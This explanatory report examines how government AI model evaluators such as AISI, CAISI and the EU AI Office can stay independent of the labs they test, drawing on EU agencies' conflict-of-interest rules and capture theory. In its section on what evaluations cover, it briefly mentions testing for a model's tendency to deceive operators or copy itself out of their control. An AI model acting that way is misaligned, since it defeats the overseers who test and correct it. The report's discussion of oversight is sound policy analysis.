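# Keeping government AI model evaluators independent of the labs they assess

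## Government model evaluators, EU risk agencies and what independence means

Government AI model evaluators are public bodies that test the most capable AI models, or commission tests of them, and report on what the models can do and how well their safeguards work. The most prominent are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. All three examine models from a few companies, known in the field as labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also depend on these labs, including for early access to unreleased models and for staff who know how to build them. An evaluator is independent if it can reach an unwelcome finding about a lab and stand by it.

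Government model evaluators depend on specialists with ties to the labs they assess. Four EU agencies, which assess the risks of food, medicines, chemicals and aircraft, have had the same problem with their industries for longer. Their record is the closest precedent for model evaluators, but it is inexact because a new medicine, unlike a new AI model in most places, needs official approval before anyone may sell it.

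### What a model evaluation involves

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the founding paper for Britain's institute, defines an evaluation as a thorough assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. These include abilities that would help someone do harm, for instance by hacking computers or making a biological weapon, and effects on society such as manipulation and discrimination. They also include the strength of the system's safeguards and any tendency to deceive its operators or copy itself out of their control.

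The evaluator obtains access to a model, sets it tasks and records how far it gets. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes testing it on "capture-the-flag" challenges and simulated attacks. In the challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the simulated attacks, it has to chain many steps together, as a real intruder would. AISI found continued improvement on the challenges and a significant jump on the simulations.

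Results like these depend on many judgements, such as which tasks to set, how long to let the model try, and whether to write "significant" or "modest" in the summary. Someone could influence any of these judgements without falsifying a number. The tests also have limits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned at the outset that evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's capabilities or prove that its safeguards work, and said the institute would not declare any system "safe".

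### The three evaluators

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the same UK department. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before and after release. In roughly its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most advanced of their time), in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. It has no regulatory powers and was founded as "not a regulator", with no responsibility for release decisions, so a lab may release a model even if it dislikes AISI's findings. Part of the case for creating AISI was that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider, including governments, could verify the results.

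CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records, but most writing about it uses the older acronym. It works through voluntary agreements. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to have their models tested before release, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements date from 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* criticises this arrangement because nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally required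 to listen to the centre.

The AI Office differs because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, in the directorate-general for digital policy. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them working on AI safety. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can first demand documents from a lab. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alarm, it can evaluate the model. It can then require changes, up to withdrawal of the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

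For evaluations, the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows requests for access that extend to source code, and allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to do the testing. The office did not wait long to use the first of its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI, the Act's term for models of this kind.)

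The AI Office can compel labs to give it access to their models, while AISI and CAISI can only request it. Legal power alone does not guarantee independence, because the office still needs staff who can understand the models it examines.

### From dossier to decision

The four EU risk agencies are the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

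1. The company runs laboratory studies and clinical trials at its own expense. It puts the results into a dossier, the file of evidence meant to show that the product works and is acceptably safe, and submits it to EMA.
2. EMA's committee of scientists, whom the member states nominate, appoints one member as rapporteur to lead the assessment and another as co-rapporteur. With their teams they go through the dossier and write assessment reports.
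3. The committee sends the company its questions. The clock stops while the company prepares answers, which may include new analyses.
4. The committee adopts an opinion for or against approval, by vote if its members cannot agree.
5. The European Commission takes the legal decision, which holds throughout the EU. It seldom departs from the opinion.

Food regulation works in much the same way. EFSA's panels assess the risk of an additive or a genetically modified crop, and the Commission and the member states then decide whether to allow it. ECHA's committees give opinions on whether to restrict or authorise the most hazardous chemicals, and the Commission again decides. EASA, by contrast, certifies aircraft itself and uses outside experts mainly to help write rules and inspect national aviation authorities.

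The law thus separates the scientific opinion from the decision, but the people who draft the opinion strongly influence the outcome. Many of them work for universities, hospitals and national institutes rather than the agency, because no agency could employ a specialist for every class of drug and every pesticide. The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) counted some 3,800 experts involved in EMA's work and around 1,200 in EFSA's. It found that none of the four agencies it audited managed conflicts of interest adequately.

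Companies want the same experts as the agencies do. A firm developing a treatment for a rare disease will consult the few doctors who know the disease well and pay for their trials, and some years later the agency will need someone with that knowledge to review the dossier. The European Court of Auditors accepted that some conflicts of interest are inevitable where expertise is scarce and industry competes for it. The auditors also pointed out that the agencies depend on industry for evidence, since most of their scientific opinions draw on research that industry carried out or financed.

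### When an interest becomes a conflict

The auditors adopted the standard definitions, which come from guidelines published in 2003 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under these guidelines, a conflict of interest exists when an official's private interests and affiliations conflict, or could conflict, with the proper performance of official duties. The guidelines distinguish three forms, which an imaginary toxicologist on a food panel can illustrate.

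A panel member has an *actual* conflict of interest if a private interest could improperly influence her current duties, for example if the panel is assessing a sweetener and its manufacturer pays her as a consultant. The conflict is *apparent* if her interests look as though they could influence her but could not, for example if the manufacturer's website lists her as an adviser but she turned the post down. It is *potential* if her interests would conflict with her duties only if those duties changed. Shares in a packaging company, for example, have no bearing on sweeteners but would matter if she joined the panel on packaging.

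A conflict of interest is "actual" when the interest and the duty really do collide, whether or not the interest has changed anything. The toxicologist who consults for the manufacturer may read the sweetener studies fairly. She may even be harder on the company than her colleagues are, because she knows where its studies are weak. An official can record and check an interest because it is a fact about someone's circumstances, whereas bias in that person's judgement is very hard to observe in a single case. The auditors noted that a conflict of interest does not necessarily imply improper conduct or corruption.

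A conflict of interest can bias an evaluator for or against the company under review. An engineer who leaves a lab for a government evaluator and keeps her shares has a reason to go easy on her former employer's next model and to be harsh on its competitors' models. Barring her only from tests of her former employer's models would not remove her reason to be harsh on competitors.

Rules therefore act on interests, because interests are visible. As a result, they will sometimes exclude a person whose judgement was sound, and they will miss anyone who leans towards industry for reasons no form covers.

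### Capture

The modern idea that an institution can be captured owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He treated regulation as a market. An industry can profit if the state uses its powers to hand out subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and politicians need votes and money. A small industry with a lot at stake finds it worthwhile to organise and pay, while members of the public mostly do not because each loses only a little. Stigler's evidence included American states' weight limits for trucks in the 1930s and the licensing of occupations.

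Daniel Carpenter and David Moss called for stricter proof of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection they edited. They objected to inferring capture from any decision that an industry likes, a habit encouraged by the strongest form of the theory, which treats capture as the normal condition of regulation. They define capture as regulation repeatedly turning away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Anyone alleging it has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's direction, and show that the industry did something that could plausibly have caused the move. A regulator that approves a bad product because it is short of staff, or because the science was wrong at the time, has failed at its job but has not been captured unless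 the industry caused the failure.

That is a demanding test, and it is even harder to apply to AI evaluators. Outsiders can compare a medicines agency's approvals and refusals with what later happened to patients, but AISI and CAISI approve nothing. If a lab influenced them, the signs might be softer wording in a report, a test that nobody ran, or a finding published a month after release. The baseline for judging influence is also open to dispute. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and asks it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the AI Office promotes the adoption of AI as well as enforcing the law on it. Staff who help industry in these ways are following their mandate, so a critic would have to argue either that they went beyond it or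 that industry had shaped the mandate in its own favour.

James Kwak, a legal scholar, widened the idea in his chapter on "cultural capture" in the same book. He thought that bribes and the hope of a job in banking left too much unexplained about financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He argued that officials lean towards the views of people they identify with, admire for their status or know socially. This influence is stronger when the questions are technical and the evidence leaves room for doubt, as it usually does with a new AI model. Even when nobody offers them anything, officials come to see the problem as the industry does, and sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

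Kwak's mechanism is plausible but hard to prove. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an official was persuaded by a good argument or by liking the people who made it, and sometimes the industry's view is correct. The mechanism also fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's insistence that capture requires intent. If evaluators and lab researchers think alike because they trained in the same few university departments, no company caused that, and "groupthink" may be the fairer word. The case for calling it capture is stronger when companies cultivate the closeness on purpose.

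Kwak does establish that a body can be free of conflicts of interest and still be captured. For example, an evaluator's staff might own no shares and have never worked for a lab, but learn which dangers to look for from the labs' own publications. After the evaluator writes one blunt report, the lab might take three weeks longer to hand over its next model, and the evaluator's next report might be milder, even though its staff have no conflicts to declare. If the lab caused the delay to get a milder report, and kept doing so, the case would meet even the stricter test. The reverse is also possible, since a panel with several members who have declared ties to industry can still reject a company's product.

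### The people who know the product

The main difficulty is that the people who best understand a product have usually worked for its makers. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), previously led OpenAI's governance team, and AISI says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. This experience is a large part of why the labs and other governments take the two bodies seriously. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from the labs would have fewer conflicts of interest on paper, but a capable model could quite possibly pass its tests without revealing much.

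Careers are only one way industry can influence an assessor. Financial and professional interests are the most familiar, such as shares, consultancy fees, research grants or a spouse's job. Whoever designs and pays for the studies also decides what data the assessor sees. Model evaluators have a more basic worry about access, because a lab that grants it voluntarily can also delay it, narrow it or attach conditions. The assessed company can also gain influence by paying for the assessment or choosing who carries it out. Political pressure can come from an evaluator's own government, which may care more about a thriving AI industry than about reporting unwelcome findings. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, political pressure counts as capture only when industry is behind it, but it weakens the report just as much when the government acts on its own initiative.

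## How EU risk agencies came to police their experts' interests

The EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis had shaken public trust in official food advice. As Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi recount in *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (2023), a study for the European Parliament, the founding regulation requires EFSA's experts to act independently of any external influence and to declare their interests. But it left EFSA to decide which interests should keep someone off a panel.

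EFSA collected declarations of interest from its first panels in 2003 and adopted a written policy on them in 2007. It based its approach on the idea that an expert can hold an interest without having a conflict of interest. EFSA (2024) still argues this in its current policy, on the grounds that people's interests, experience and activities are what make them experts, and that too broad a definition of conflict would penalise legitimate work.

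The distinction is reasonable, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides when an interest has become a conflict. In EFSA's early years, its staff made that decision without clear criteria. The European Court of Auditors later found an EFSA scientific body reviewing a concept that most of its members had already promoted in publications and workshops. In another case, two experts were advising a private organisation while they reviewed the same concept for EFSA. EFSA had seen no conflict in either case. It told the auditors that such concepts usually came from international standards older than EFSA, and that nobody becomes an expert without deep involvement in a subject.

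### The chair who left for ILSI

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) is a non-profit that publishes research on nutrition and food safety. A former Coca-Cola executive founded it in 1978, and food and chemical companies help fund it. Diána Bánáti held a position at its European branch while she chaired EFSA's management board.

José Bové, a member of the European Parliament, exposed the link in September 2010, and Bánáti said she would give up the ILSI post. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, gives the fullest account of what followed in its chronology *Conflicts of interest scandals at EFSA* (2017). In February 2011 the group reported that four more board members had industry links. In May 2012 Bánáti resigned from EFSA to become an executive director at ILSI.

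The board oversees EFSA's administration and strategy and takes no part in scientific assessments, so Bánáti had no vote on whether any additive was safe. But the board adopts the agency's independence policy. It adopted a new one in December 2011, five months before Bánáti, its chair, left for a body funded by the food industry.

No rule prevented her move. EU officials must report any new job for two years after they leave, but the European Court of Auditors found that this duty did not extend to board members or outside experts. The agencies replied that they had no legal power over the later careers of people they did not employ. EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025), now in force, requires former board members to tell EFSA for two years about any work that overlaps with its own, and EFSA publishes a register of that work. A chair who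 made the same move now would have to disclose it but would not need permission.

### Parliament's yearly lever

Every year the European Parliament votes on whether to approve EFSA's accounts, a step known as discharge. Delaying approval is a public reprimand, but it doesn't reduce the agency's budget because the money has already been spent. Parliament does not choose EFSA's experts or direct their work, but it can set out the changes it wants in the resolution that comes with the vote.

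In May 2011 Parliament used a discharge resolution to ask the Court of Auditors for a full analysis of how the agencies managed conflicts of interest. A year later it postponed approval of the 2010 accounts of both EFSA and EMA. According to the auditors, it did so because it was dissatisfied with how the two agencies handled conflicts in general. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes EFSA's six-month delay to outrage over Bánáti, but her move can't fully explain the postponements because it had nothing to do with EMA.

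EMA was already tightening its rules. It put its experts' declarations online in September 2011. In April 2012 it revised its policy again and introduced a procedure for experts who hide an interest, and in June it added one for board members. EMA presented these steps to the auditors as part of eight years of steady improvement, but the timing suggests that pressure helped.

Parliament was easier on EASA. In May 2012 it worried that an engineer hired from an aircraft manufacturer might help certify the aircraft she had worked on there, but it accepted EASA's answer that several people take each technical decision together. Four months later the auditors were much less satisfied.

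### What the auditors found

In Special Report 15/2012, adopted on 5 September 2012, the European Court of Auditors examined whether EASA, ECHA, EFSA and EMA had adequate policies on conflicts of interest and followed them. Its staff sent the agencies a questionnaire, interviewed managers and boards, and read declarations, minutes and personnel files. They also checked how each agency had handled individual cases, including some reported in the press. Because no single EU law covered conflicts of interest, they measured the agencies mainly against the OECD guidelines.

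The auditors' conclusion that none of the four agencies managed conflicts of interest adequately was about procedures, and does not show whether any scientific opinion was wrong. They did not try to establish whether any expert had been biased, which they thought would require arbitrary judgements, and they did not assess how the agencies weigh industry-funded research.

The agencies' failings varied considerably. EASA had its own conflict-of-interest policy in only one department, and it did not routinely collect declarations of interest from its staff, board members, appeal board or experts.

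ECHA had a conflict-of-interest policy, and its staff filled in declarations when they joined, but the agency put the forms in sealed envelopes in the personnel files, where nobody read them. When the auditors opened some, they found that a senior official had declared a rental arrangement with a company that had many applications before the agency. Another had worked for a large company whose applications his own unit was handling. ECHA replied that the staff concerned had always spoken up when such a file came in and had never worked on one. That may well be true, but it means ECHA was relying entirely on officials to speak up, since nobody used the declarations to check for conflicts.

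EFSA and EMA had the most advanced systems. EMA's was the clearest, with a table that linked each type of interest to a specific restriction, but the agency did not always apply it. Two experts who had worked for drug companies received the lowest risk rating when they should have had a higher one. The rules had holes too:

- An expert could sit on a scientific committee without restriction even if his wife owned a large shareholding in a drug company.
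- A researcher with a current grant from a company could lead the assessment of that company's medicine.
- A patients' group could take part in EMA's work even if one drug company provided all its money.

In one case, EMA decided that a member of one of its scientific committees had interests that disqualified him, but it could not dismiss him because the European Commission had appointed him. He kept attending meetings, and the Commission reappointed him for three years. His updated declaration no longer mentioned the interests and was inconsistent with his published CV.

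EFSA's weakness was inconsistency. Two of its board members had given up posts at an industry-funded organisation after media criticism, while six of its experts kept their links to it. The auditors did not name the organisation, but EFSA identified it as ILSI in its reply.

The Court made eleven recommendations. It said that EASA should write a conflict-of-interest policy, and that all four agencies should screen candidates before appointment, judge declarations by clear criteria and check them against information they already held, such as CVs. The agencies should also publish the interests that experts declare at meetings, set penalties for concealment, train everyone involved and address the jobs people take after they leave. EASA and EMA should hold national authorities that work for them to a comparable standard. The Court also suggested that EU lawmakers consider common rules for all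 agencies.

The agencies accepted much of this but disputed the verdict. EASA and ECHA replied in almost identical words that they knew of no decision compromised by an undue interest. EASA's statement is weak evidence, because it had not been collecting the declarations that might have revealed such a decision. EFSA's reply was better supported. In 2011 it had screened more than 8,000 declarations and excluded experts from all or part of its activities on 356 occasions. It also pointed out that a panel of 21 scientists reaches its opinions collectively, which limits any one member's influence. EMA maintained that its management of conflicts was adequate, and warned that rules that drove away the best experts could lead to worse assessments and harm public health.

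All four agencies had a fair complaint about timing, because the auditors finished their fieldwork in October 2011 and did not evaluate anything the agencies put into practice later. The audit therefore did not cover EFSA's December 2011 policy, which barred industry employees from its panels, or the detailed rules that followed. *EFSA to implement updated rules on conflicts of interest* (FoodNavigator, 2012) reported that those rules covered staff, board members and contractors as well as experts.

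EFSA (2012) announced the results of a more favorable review on the day the Court adopted its report. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had reviewed the agency's overall performance and found that it was meeting its obligation to operate independently. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that EFSA treated the auditors' criticisms as already dealt with.

### Counting the conflicts

In 2013 Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from its own count that 59 percent of EFSA's panel experts had a financial conflict of interest, and the press covered the finding widely. The group's *Recruitment Errors* (2017) repeated the count for the 211 experts then on the ten panels and put the figure at 46 percent.

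The group read every expert's declaration and CV and looked back five years. It counted a direct conflict if a company that EFSA regulates had paid the expert or the expert's research team, for instance through a consultancy or a grant, or if the expert owned shares in such a company. It counted an indirect conflict if the expert held a position in an organisation that got more than 20 percent of its funding from such companies. It left out intellectual commitments, such as a long public defence of a theory, because it thought a panel with varied views could balance them.

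By this method, 26.5 percent of the experts had a direct conflict, 30.3 percent had an indirect one and 10.9 percent had both. About two in five of the experts in the 46 percent were counted only because of money that went to an organisation. One of these organisations was Fraunhofer, a large German research body that gets at least 35 percent of its income from the private sector. It is debatable whether a Fraunhofer chemist really depends on the food industry.

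EFSA's rules did not treat most such ties as conflicts. Under them, EFSA checked whether an interest overlapped with the subject of the expert's panel and, if it was research money, whether it exceeded a quarter of the expert's research budget. An expert could pass both tests and still be counted in the campaigners' total. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that EFSA had followed its rules when it appointed experts with industry research grants, but objected to the rules for allowing it.

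The count is best read as a measure of how much contact EFSA's experts had with industry money, not of bias. The group itself said that identifying a financial conflict was not a judgement on anyone's integrity. The fall from 59 to 46 percent is hard to interpret because the 2017 method was simpler and, as the group acknowledged, experts might have left more out of their declarations. The reappointments support the group's case that EFSA paid little attention to industry ties. Just over half the 2017 experts had served on the previous panels, and 59 percent of these had been counted as having financial conflicts in 2013, the same share as among all experts that year. If EFSA had preferred people with fewer ties when it renewed its panels, the share among those it kept should have been lower.

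### Four years of demands and a new policy

By 2017 Parliament had been making much the same demand in its discharge resolutions for four years. In April 2014, as Corporate Europe Observatory records, it called on EFSA to impose a two-year cooling-off period on "all material interests related to the commercial agrifood sector". EFSA reworded its policy that July but did not impose this cooling-off period. In October 2015 the agency told Parliament that its existing system avoided conflicts while still letting it attract suitable experts. Parliament rejected this justification in 2016 and criticised the draft of a new policy in April 2017.

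EFSA's board adopted that policy in June 2017. According to Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA rules for managing competing interests* (2017), it applied to the panels that began work in July 2018. "Independence is not black and white," EFSA said in a press release that WiredGov carried as *EFSA reinforces independence policy* (2017), defending the balance it had struck between attracting experts and guarding against influence.

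Outside consultants evaluated the system in 2023 and, according to EFSA's summary (EFSA, 2023), found it robust, with only minor problems. They drew on 37 interviews and a survey with 256 responses. Nearly everyone they consulted worked for EFSA, advised it or dealt with it regularly, so the finding is better evidence of how the system ran than of whether its definitions were right. In the presentation *EFSA Independence Framework*, Venier (2025), one of the agency's lawyers, also reports that the consultants warned the system could come under strain as EFSA outsourced more scientific work.

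The board revised the policy in June 2024, and the detailed rules followed in March 2025. EFSA (2024) announced that staff of national bodies who do the same work as EFSA's working groups must now meet the same standards. EFSA's executive director now judges the interests of board members, who previously judged one another's. This is an improvement, although the board appoints the director. Since 2014, EFSA has made some concessions on the three points that Parliament cared about most, but has not gone as far as Parliament asked.

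### The panel's mandate or the agency's remit

EFSA compares an expert's interests with the mandate of the panel the expert is joining. Parliament wants it to compare them with everything EFSA does. The difference matters because each panel covers only part of what a food company does. A scientist who advises a dairy company on packaging has no interest that overlaps with the work of a plant health panel, but may still not want to upset the dairy industry.

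In 2018 Parliament called the mandate test the biggest limitation of EFSA's old policy, a limitation the new policy had kept. It wanted the agency to consider interests in any company whose products EFSA assesses, and in any organisation those companies fund. Corporate Europe Observatory noticed that EFSA's press release had described the 2017 rules as covering the agency's whole remit, although the policy itself was limited to the panel's mandate.

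EFSA argues that a wider test would go beyond what impartiality requires and deprive it of expertise it needs. Vos and colleagues rated EFSA's independence policy positively overall and warned that a wider test might conflict with scientific excellence. EFSA's argument is strongest for small specialisms, where losing two or three people could leave a panel without anyone who knows the subject. It is weaker for large fields with many university scientists, but the rules don't distinguish between the two.

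Parliament has won part of this argument. Anyone who currently works for an affected company, or holds shares in one, cannot join any EFSA panel, whatever its subject. Other paid roles count as employment if they bring in more than a quarter of a person's earnings. Below that level, a scientist may consult for a food company and still sit on or chair a panel if the work lies outside the panel's mandate, but must stay out of any agenda item related to the interest. Parliament was still asking for the wider test in 2020, but the March 2025 rules do not include it.

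A mandate test would exempt very few interests from scrutiny at a government AI evaluator. A handful of labs make nearly all the models the evaluator tests, and its cyber and biology teams may be examining the same model. Someone who advises a lab on biological risks would have much the same reason to go easy on that lab in a cyber test.

### Two years' distance

EFSA conceded the two-year cooling-off period in 2017, after refusing it in 2014 and 2015. Managers, employees, consultants and scientific advisers of private bodies must now wait two years after that work ends before joining a panel on the same subject. EFSA says it values industry experience but has to address the perception of regulatory "capture" that some past ties create. It applies the same wait to people who worked for campaign groups.

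Parliament got the two-year wait it wanted, but with narrower coverage than it sought. The wait applies only to work within the panel's mandate, except for former employees of the food industry and its lobby groups, who must wait whatever the subject of their work. Under EFSA's 2025 rules, a scientist can sell her shares in a food company and join a panel immediately. Experts who now work for public institutions can also attend meetings that review pesticide assessments despite recent industry work, unless the pesticide dossier comes from a company they worked for or advised in the previous two years.

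EFSA goes further than Parliament asked in one respect. A former industry employee can join a panel after two years but cannot chair it until five years have passed. EFSA rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal of five years for everyone. Two years is a compromise, long enough for most contracts and current projects to end but hardly long enough for someone to lose touch with former colleagues.

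### A quarter of the research budget

Research funding has been the hardest of the three issues to settle, because it was the largest source of the financial conflicts that Corporate Europe Observatory counted in 2013. Before 2017, EFSA treated industry funding as a problem only if it exceeded 25 percent of the research budget an expert managed. The first drafts of the new policy left research funding out of the cooling-off period. After Parliament protested, the final version included it, but only above the same 25 percent threshold.

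Parliament wanted no threshold, reasoning that a grant can matter more to a scientist than a consultancy fee, since it pays for staff and equipment and may need renewing. A percentage is also a poor guide to dependence, because a fifth of a large laboratory's budget could pay several people's salaries. Corporate Europe Observatory gave the example of a vice-chair of EFSA's pesticides panel who was receiving research funds from the pesticide industry's European lobby group.

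EFSA answers that good scientists do research, and that governments have encouraged them to do it with companies. In 2023 a group of its board members said that most of the agency's experts worked on projects funded by both public and private money, and that stricter rules could shrink the pool of experts. They added that a 2019 law on the transparency of food assessments had strengthened the requirement for EFSA's scientists to be active in research. If most experts do have mixed funding, banning those with industry money would leave EFSA with far fewer to choose from. But it would also support Parliament's point that industry money reaches far into the field.

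In 2020 Parliament objected that EFSA applied the threshold to each private source separately, so an expert could take 20 percent from each of several companies. EFSA's 2025 rules add all private sources together. In their example, an expert has 200,000 euros over two years for research in the panel's field. The expert cannot join the panel if 60,000 euros of that (30 percent) come from private sources, but has no conflict if 40,000 euros (20 percent) do. The expert also has 800,000 euros for research on other subjects, which does not count even if it all comes from companies.

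Parliament's demand to abolish the 25 percent threshold remains unmet, and private contributions to publicly funded projects still do not count towards it. In 2017, Corporate Europe Observatory considered this exemption a step backwards, because pesticide companies had been closely involved in EU-funded projects that produced methods for assessing pesticides. The board members who reviewed the policy in 2023 also doubted that company money in joint projects always serves the public interest. They recommended further analysis and a comparison with other EU agencies, but the 2024 policy kept the exemption.

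## How declarations of interest are screened

EFSA can apply its 25 percent threshold only if it knows where an expert's research money comes from, and it learns this mainly from the expert. It also relies mainly on experts to disclose their jobs, consultancies, shares and family ties. Experts list these interests on a form, and officials sort the entries to determine which files each expert may work on.

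EFSA's current rules have applied since 28 March 2025. EMA revised its Policy 0044, which covers its committee members and outside experts, in light of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The current version took effect on 1 May 2025.

### Direct and indirect interests

The fullest account of how the European Medicines Agency (EMA) screens declarations is its annual report on independence, *2025* (2026). Experts must update their declarations every year, and sooner if anything changes. EMA's system then assigns each declaration one of three interest levels: none, indirect or direct.

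A direct interest ties the expert personally to a company that makes medicines or medical devices or works in biotechnology. Employment, consultancy, a strategic advisory role and shares all count. So does helping to develop a medicine under an agreement with a company, even if the expert does the work at a university.

An indirect interest comes through someone else, such as a company's grant to the expert's hospital or her husband's job at a drug firm. EMA also classes investigators, the doctors who run company-sponsored clinical trials, as having indirect interests. This is lenient, since a lead investigator may care more about a drug's success than someone with a few shares in its maker. The classification matters less because EMA applies the same three-year cooling-off period to former investigators as to former employees and consultants.

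The number of experts with an indirect interest depends heavily on the definition. At the end of 2025 EMA had 5,276 experts, of whom 971 had indirect interests, up from 403 a year earlier. The number rose because the new policy required experts to declare any affiliation to a research organisation, and many of them work for universities or hospitals. The change led to very few restrictions, because universities and hospitals rarely submit medicines for approval.

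### From interest to restriction

After this first sorting by level, EMA's secretariat reviews the form again before each procedure, considering what the interest is, how recent it is and what the expert would be doing. It may let the expert take part fully, exclude her from all EMA work, or recuse her from some assessments while she continues with others. A recusal can cover one product, every product for the same disease, or everything a particular company makes.

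Suppose a cardiologist is running a company's trial of a heart-failure drug. EMA would keep her out of the assessment of that drug and other heart-failure drugs, because she might help the trial drug by being hard on a competitor. She could still assess another company's cancer drug. If she decided to take a job with a drug company, she would have to tell EMA at once. Two experts reported such decisions in 2025, and EMA immediately barred both from all its activities.

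EFSA does more of its screening when an expert applies to join a panel. Its bar on current industry employees and shareholders, its two-year wait and its 25 percent limit all determine whether the expert is admitted. It uses recusal mainly for small consultancies outside the panel's field.

EMA's approach makes better use of scarce specialists, because an expert with a tie to one company can still advise the agency on everything else. It also makes more work for staff, who have to check which restrictions apply to each expert before every meeting. EFSA's thresholds are simpler to apply, but under them the agency treats an expert with 24 percent private funding much like one with none.

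### What the checks found in 2025

EMA compares every new expert's form with the expert's CV. In 2025 it checked 934 people's forms and found errors in 46, or 4.9 percent. The worrying errors were in 15 forms, 1.6 percent of the total, which left out recent work for a company (a job, a consultancy or a trial) that appeared in the expert's own CV. Another 14 experts left out their research organisation, which the new policy required them to declare. Ten declared something they did not need to, and seven made minor mistakes such as a wrong date.

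The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also checks afterwards whether its staff applied the rules. For meetings held between May and December 2025, it checked a random sample of 225 members of its committees and other groups and made 23 findings. In 17, an expert's form did not match the CV or another version of the form, and EMA should have asked the expert to explain. The other six concerned out-of-date forms, incomplete minutes and insufficient records. EMA staff, who were checking their own agency's work, concluded that none of these problems had let anyone with a competing interest into a discussion they should have been kept out of.

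Two other cases in 2025 were more serious. One expert had not declared financial interests and another had not declared a current consultancy for a drug company, and both interests were incompatible with their work for EMA. One expert gave up the interest, while the other kept it and stopped working for the agency. EMA has a "breach of trust" procedure for people who conceal interests, but it did not open one in either case because it judged that neither expert had been dishonest or grossly negligent. This leniency may help, because experts who fear punishment for an honest mistake may be slower to correct it. But it also means that an expert who hides an interest and claims to have forgotten it risks little more than having to give it up.

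According to its annual activity report, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2026) processed 3,089 declarations from scientific experts and found eight conflicts of interest, four of them in pesticides. It excluded the people concerned from the relevant groups. It also checked a random sample of 30 experts and found that all 30 had submitted complete forms and that its staff had assessed them correctly.

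Thirty is a small sample. If one EFSA form in 20 were incomplete, which is close to the error rate among EMA's new experts, a sample of 30 would still contain no incomplete forms about a fifth of the time.

The results were much worse for outsourced work, where EFSA pays outside organisations and individual advisers to do part of an assessment. EFSA examined 28 individual declarations and found omissions in 14. People had left out jobs, occasional consultancies, research projects, seats on scientific advisory bodies and memberships of learned societies. After asking for corrections or explanations, EFSA decided that none of the 14 had a conflict of interest, in some cases because the interest had already ended or had nothing to do with the contract.

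EFSA found no harm from the omissions, but half is a high proportion even in a small sample. It also bears out the warning EFSA's consultants gave in 2023 that outsourcing could strain the system. EFSA spent more than 35 million euros on grants and procurement in 2025 and plans to outsource more, especially in assessing companies' products, so that it can work faster. In 2025 it trained the staff who screen these declarations, and it intends to move the forms into its electronic system.

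### Eight conflicts or nearly half

The eight conflicts EFSA found equal about 0.3 percent of the declarations it processed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in its last count, in 2017, that 46 percent of EFSA's panel experts had conflicts of interest. The figures can both be right because EFSA counts breaches of its rules, while the campaign group counts ties to industry.

Suppose a toxicologist on the pesticides panel stopped consulting for one pesticide company three years ago and gets 15 percent of her research budget from another. The campaigners would count her as having a direct financial conflict, because they looked back five years and set no minimum for research funding. EFSA would find no conflict, because the consultancy ended more than two years ago and the funding is below 25 percent of her budget.

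The two counts also cover different people at different times. The campaigners looked only at panel members, while EFSA's total includes members of working groups and others who attend its scientific meetings. EFSA appointed its current panels in July 2024, so most candidates with a disqualifying interest had probably dropped out, or never applied, before the 2025 declarations came in. A yearly check on people who have already passed screening should therefore find few conflicts.

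EFSA's low figure is therefore good evidence that its experts follow its rules, but almost no evidence of how close they are to industry. EMA's report is more informative about industry ties because it also gives the number of experts who have declared any interest.

### What a form cannot catch

EMA checks new experts by comparing their declaration of interests with their CV, both of which they write themselves. This catches an expert who lists a consultancy on the CV and forgets to declare it, but not one who leaves it out of both. EMA's two serious cases show that experts do omit disqualifying interests, and the number of undetected omissions is unknown.

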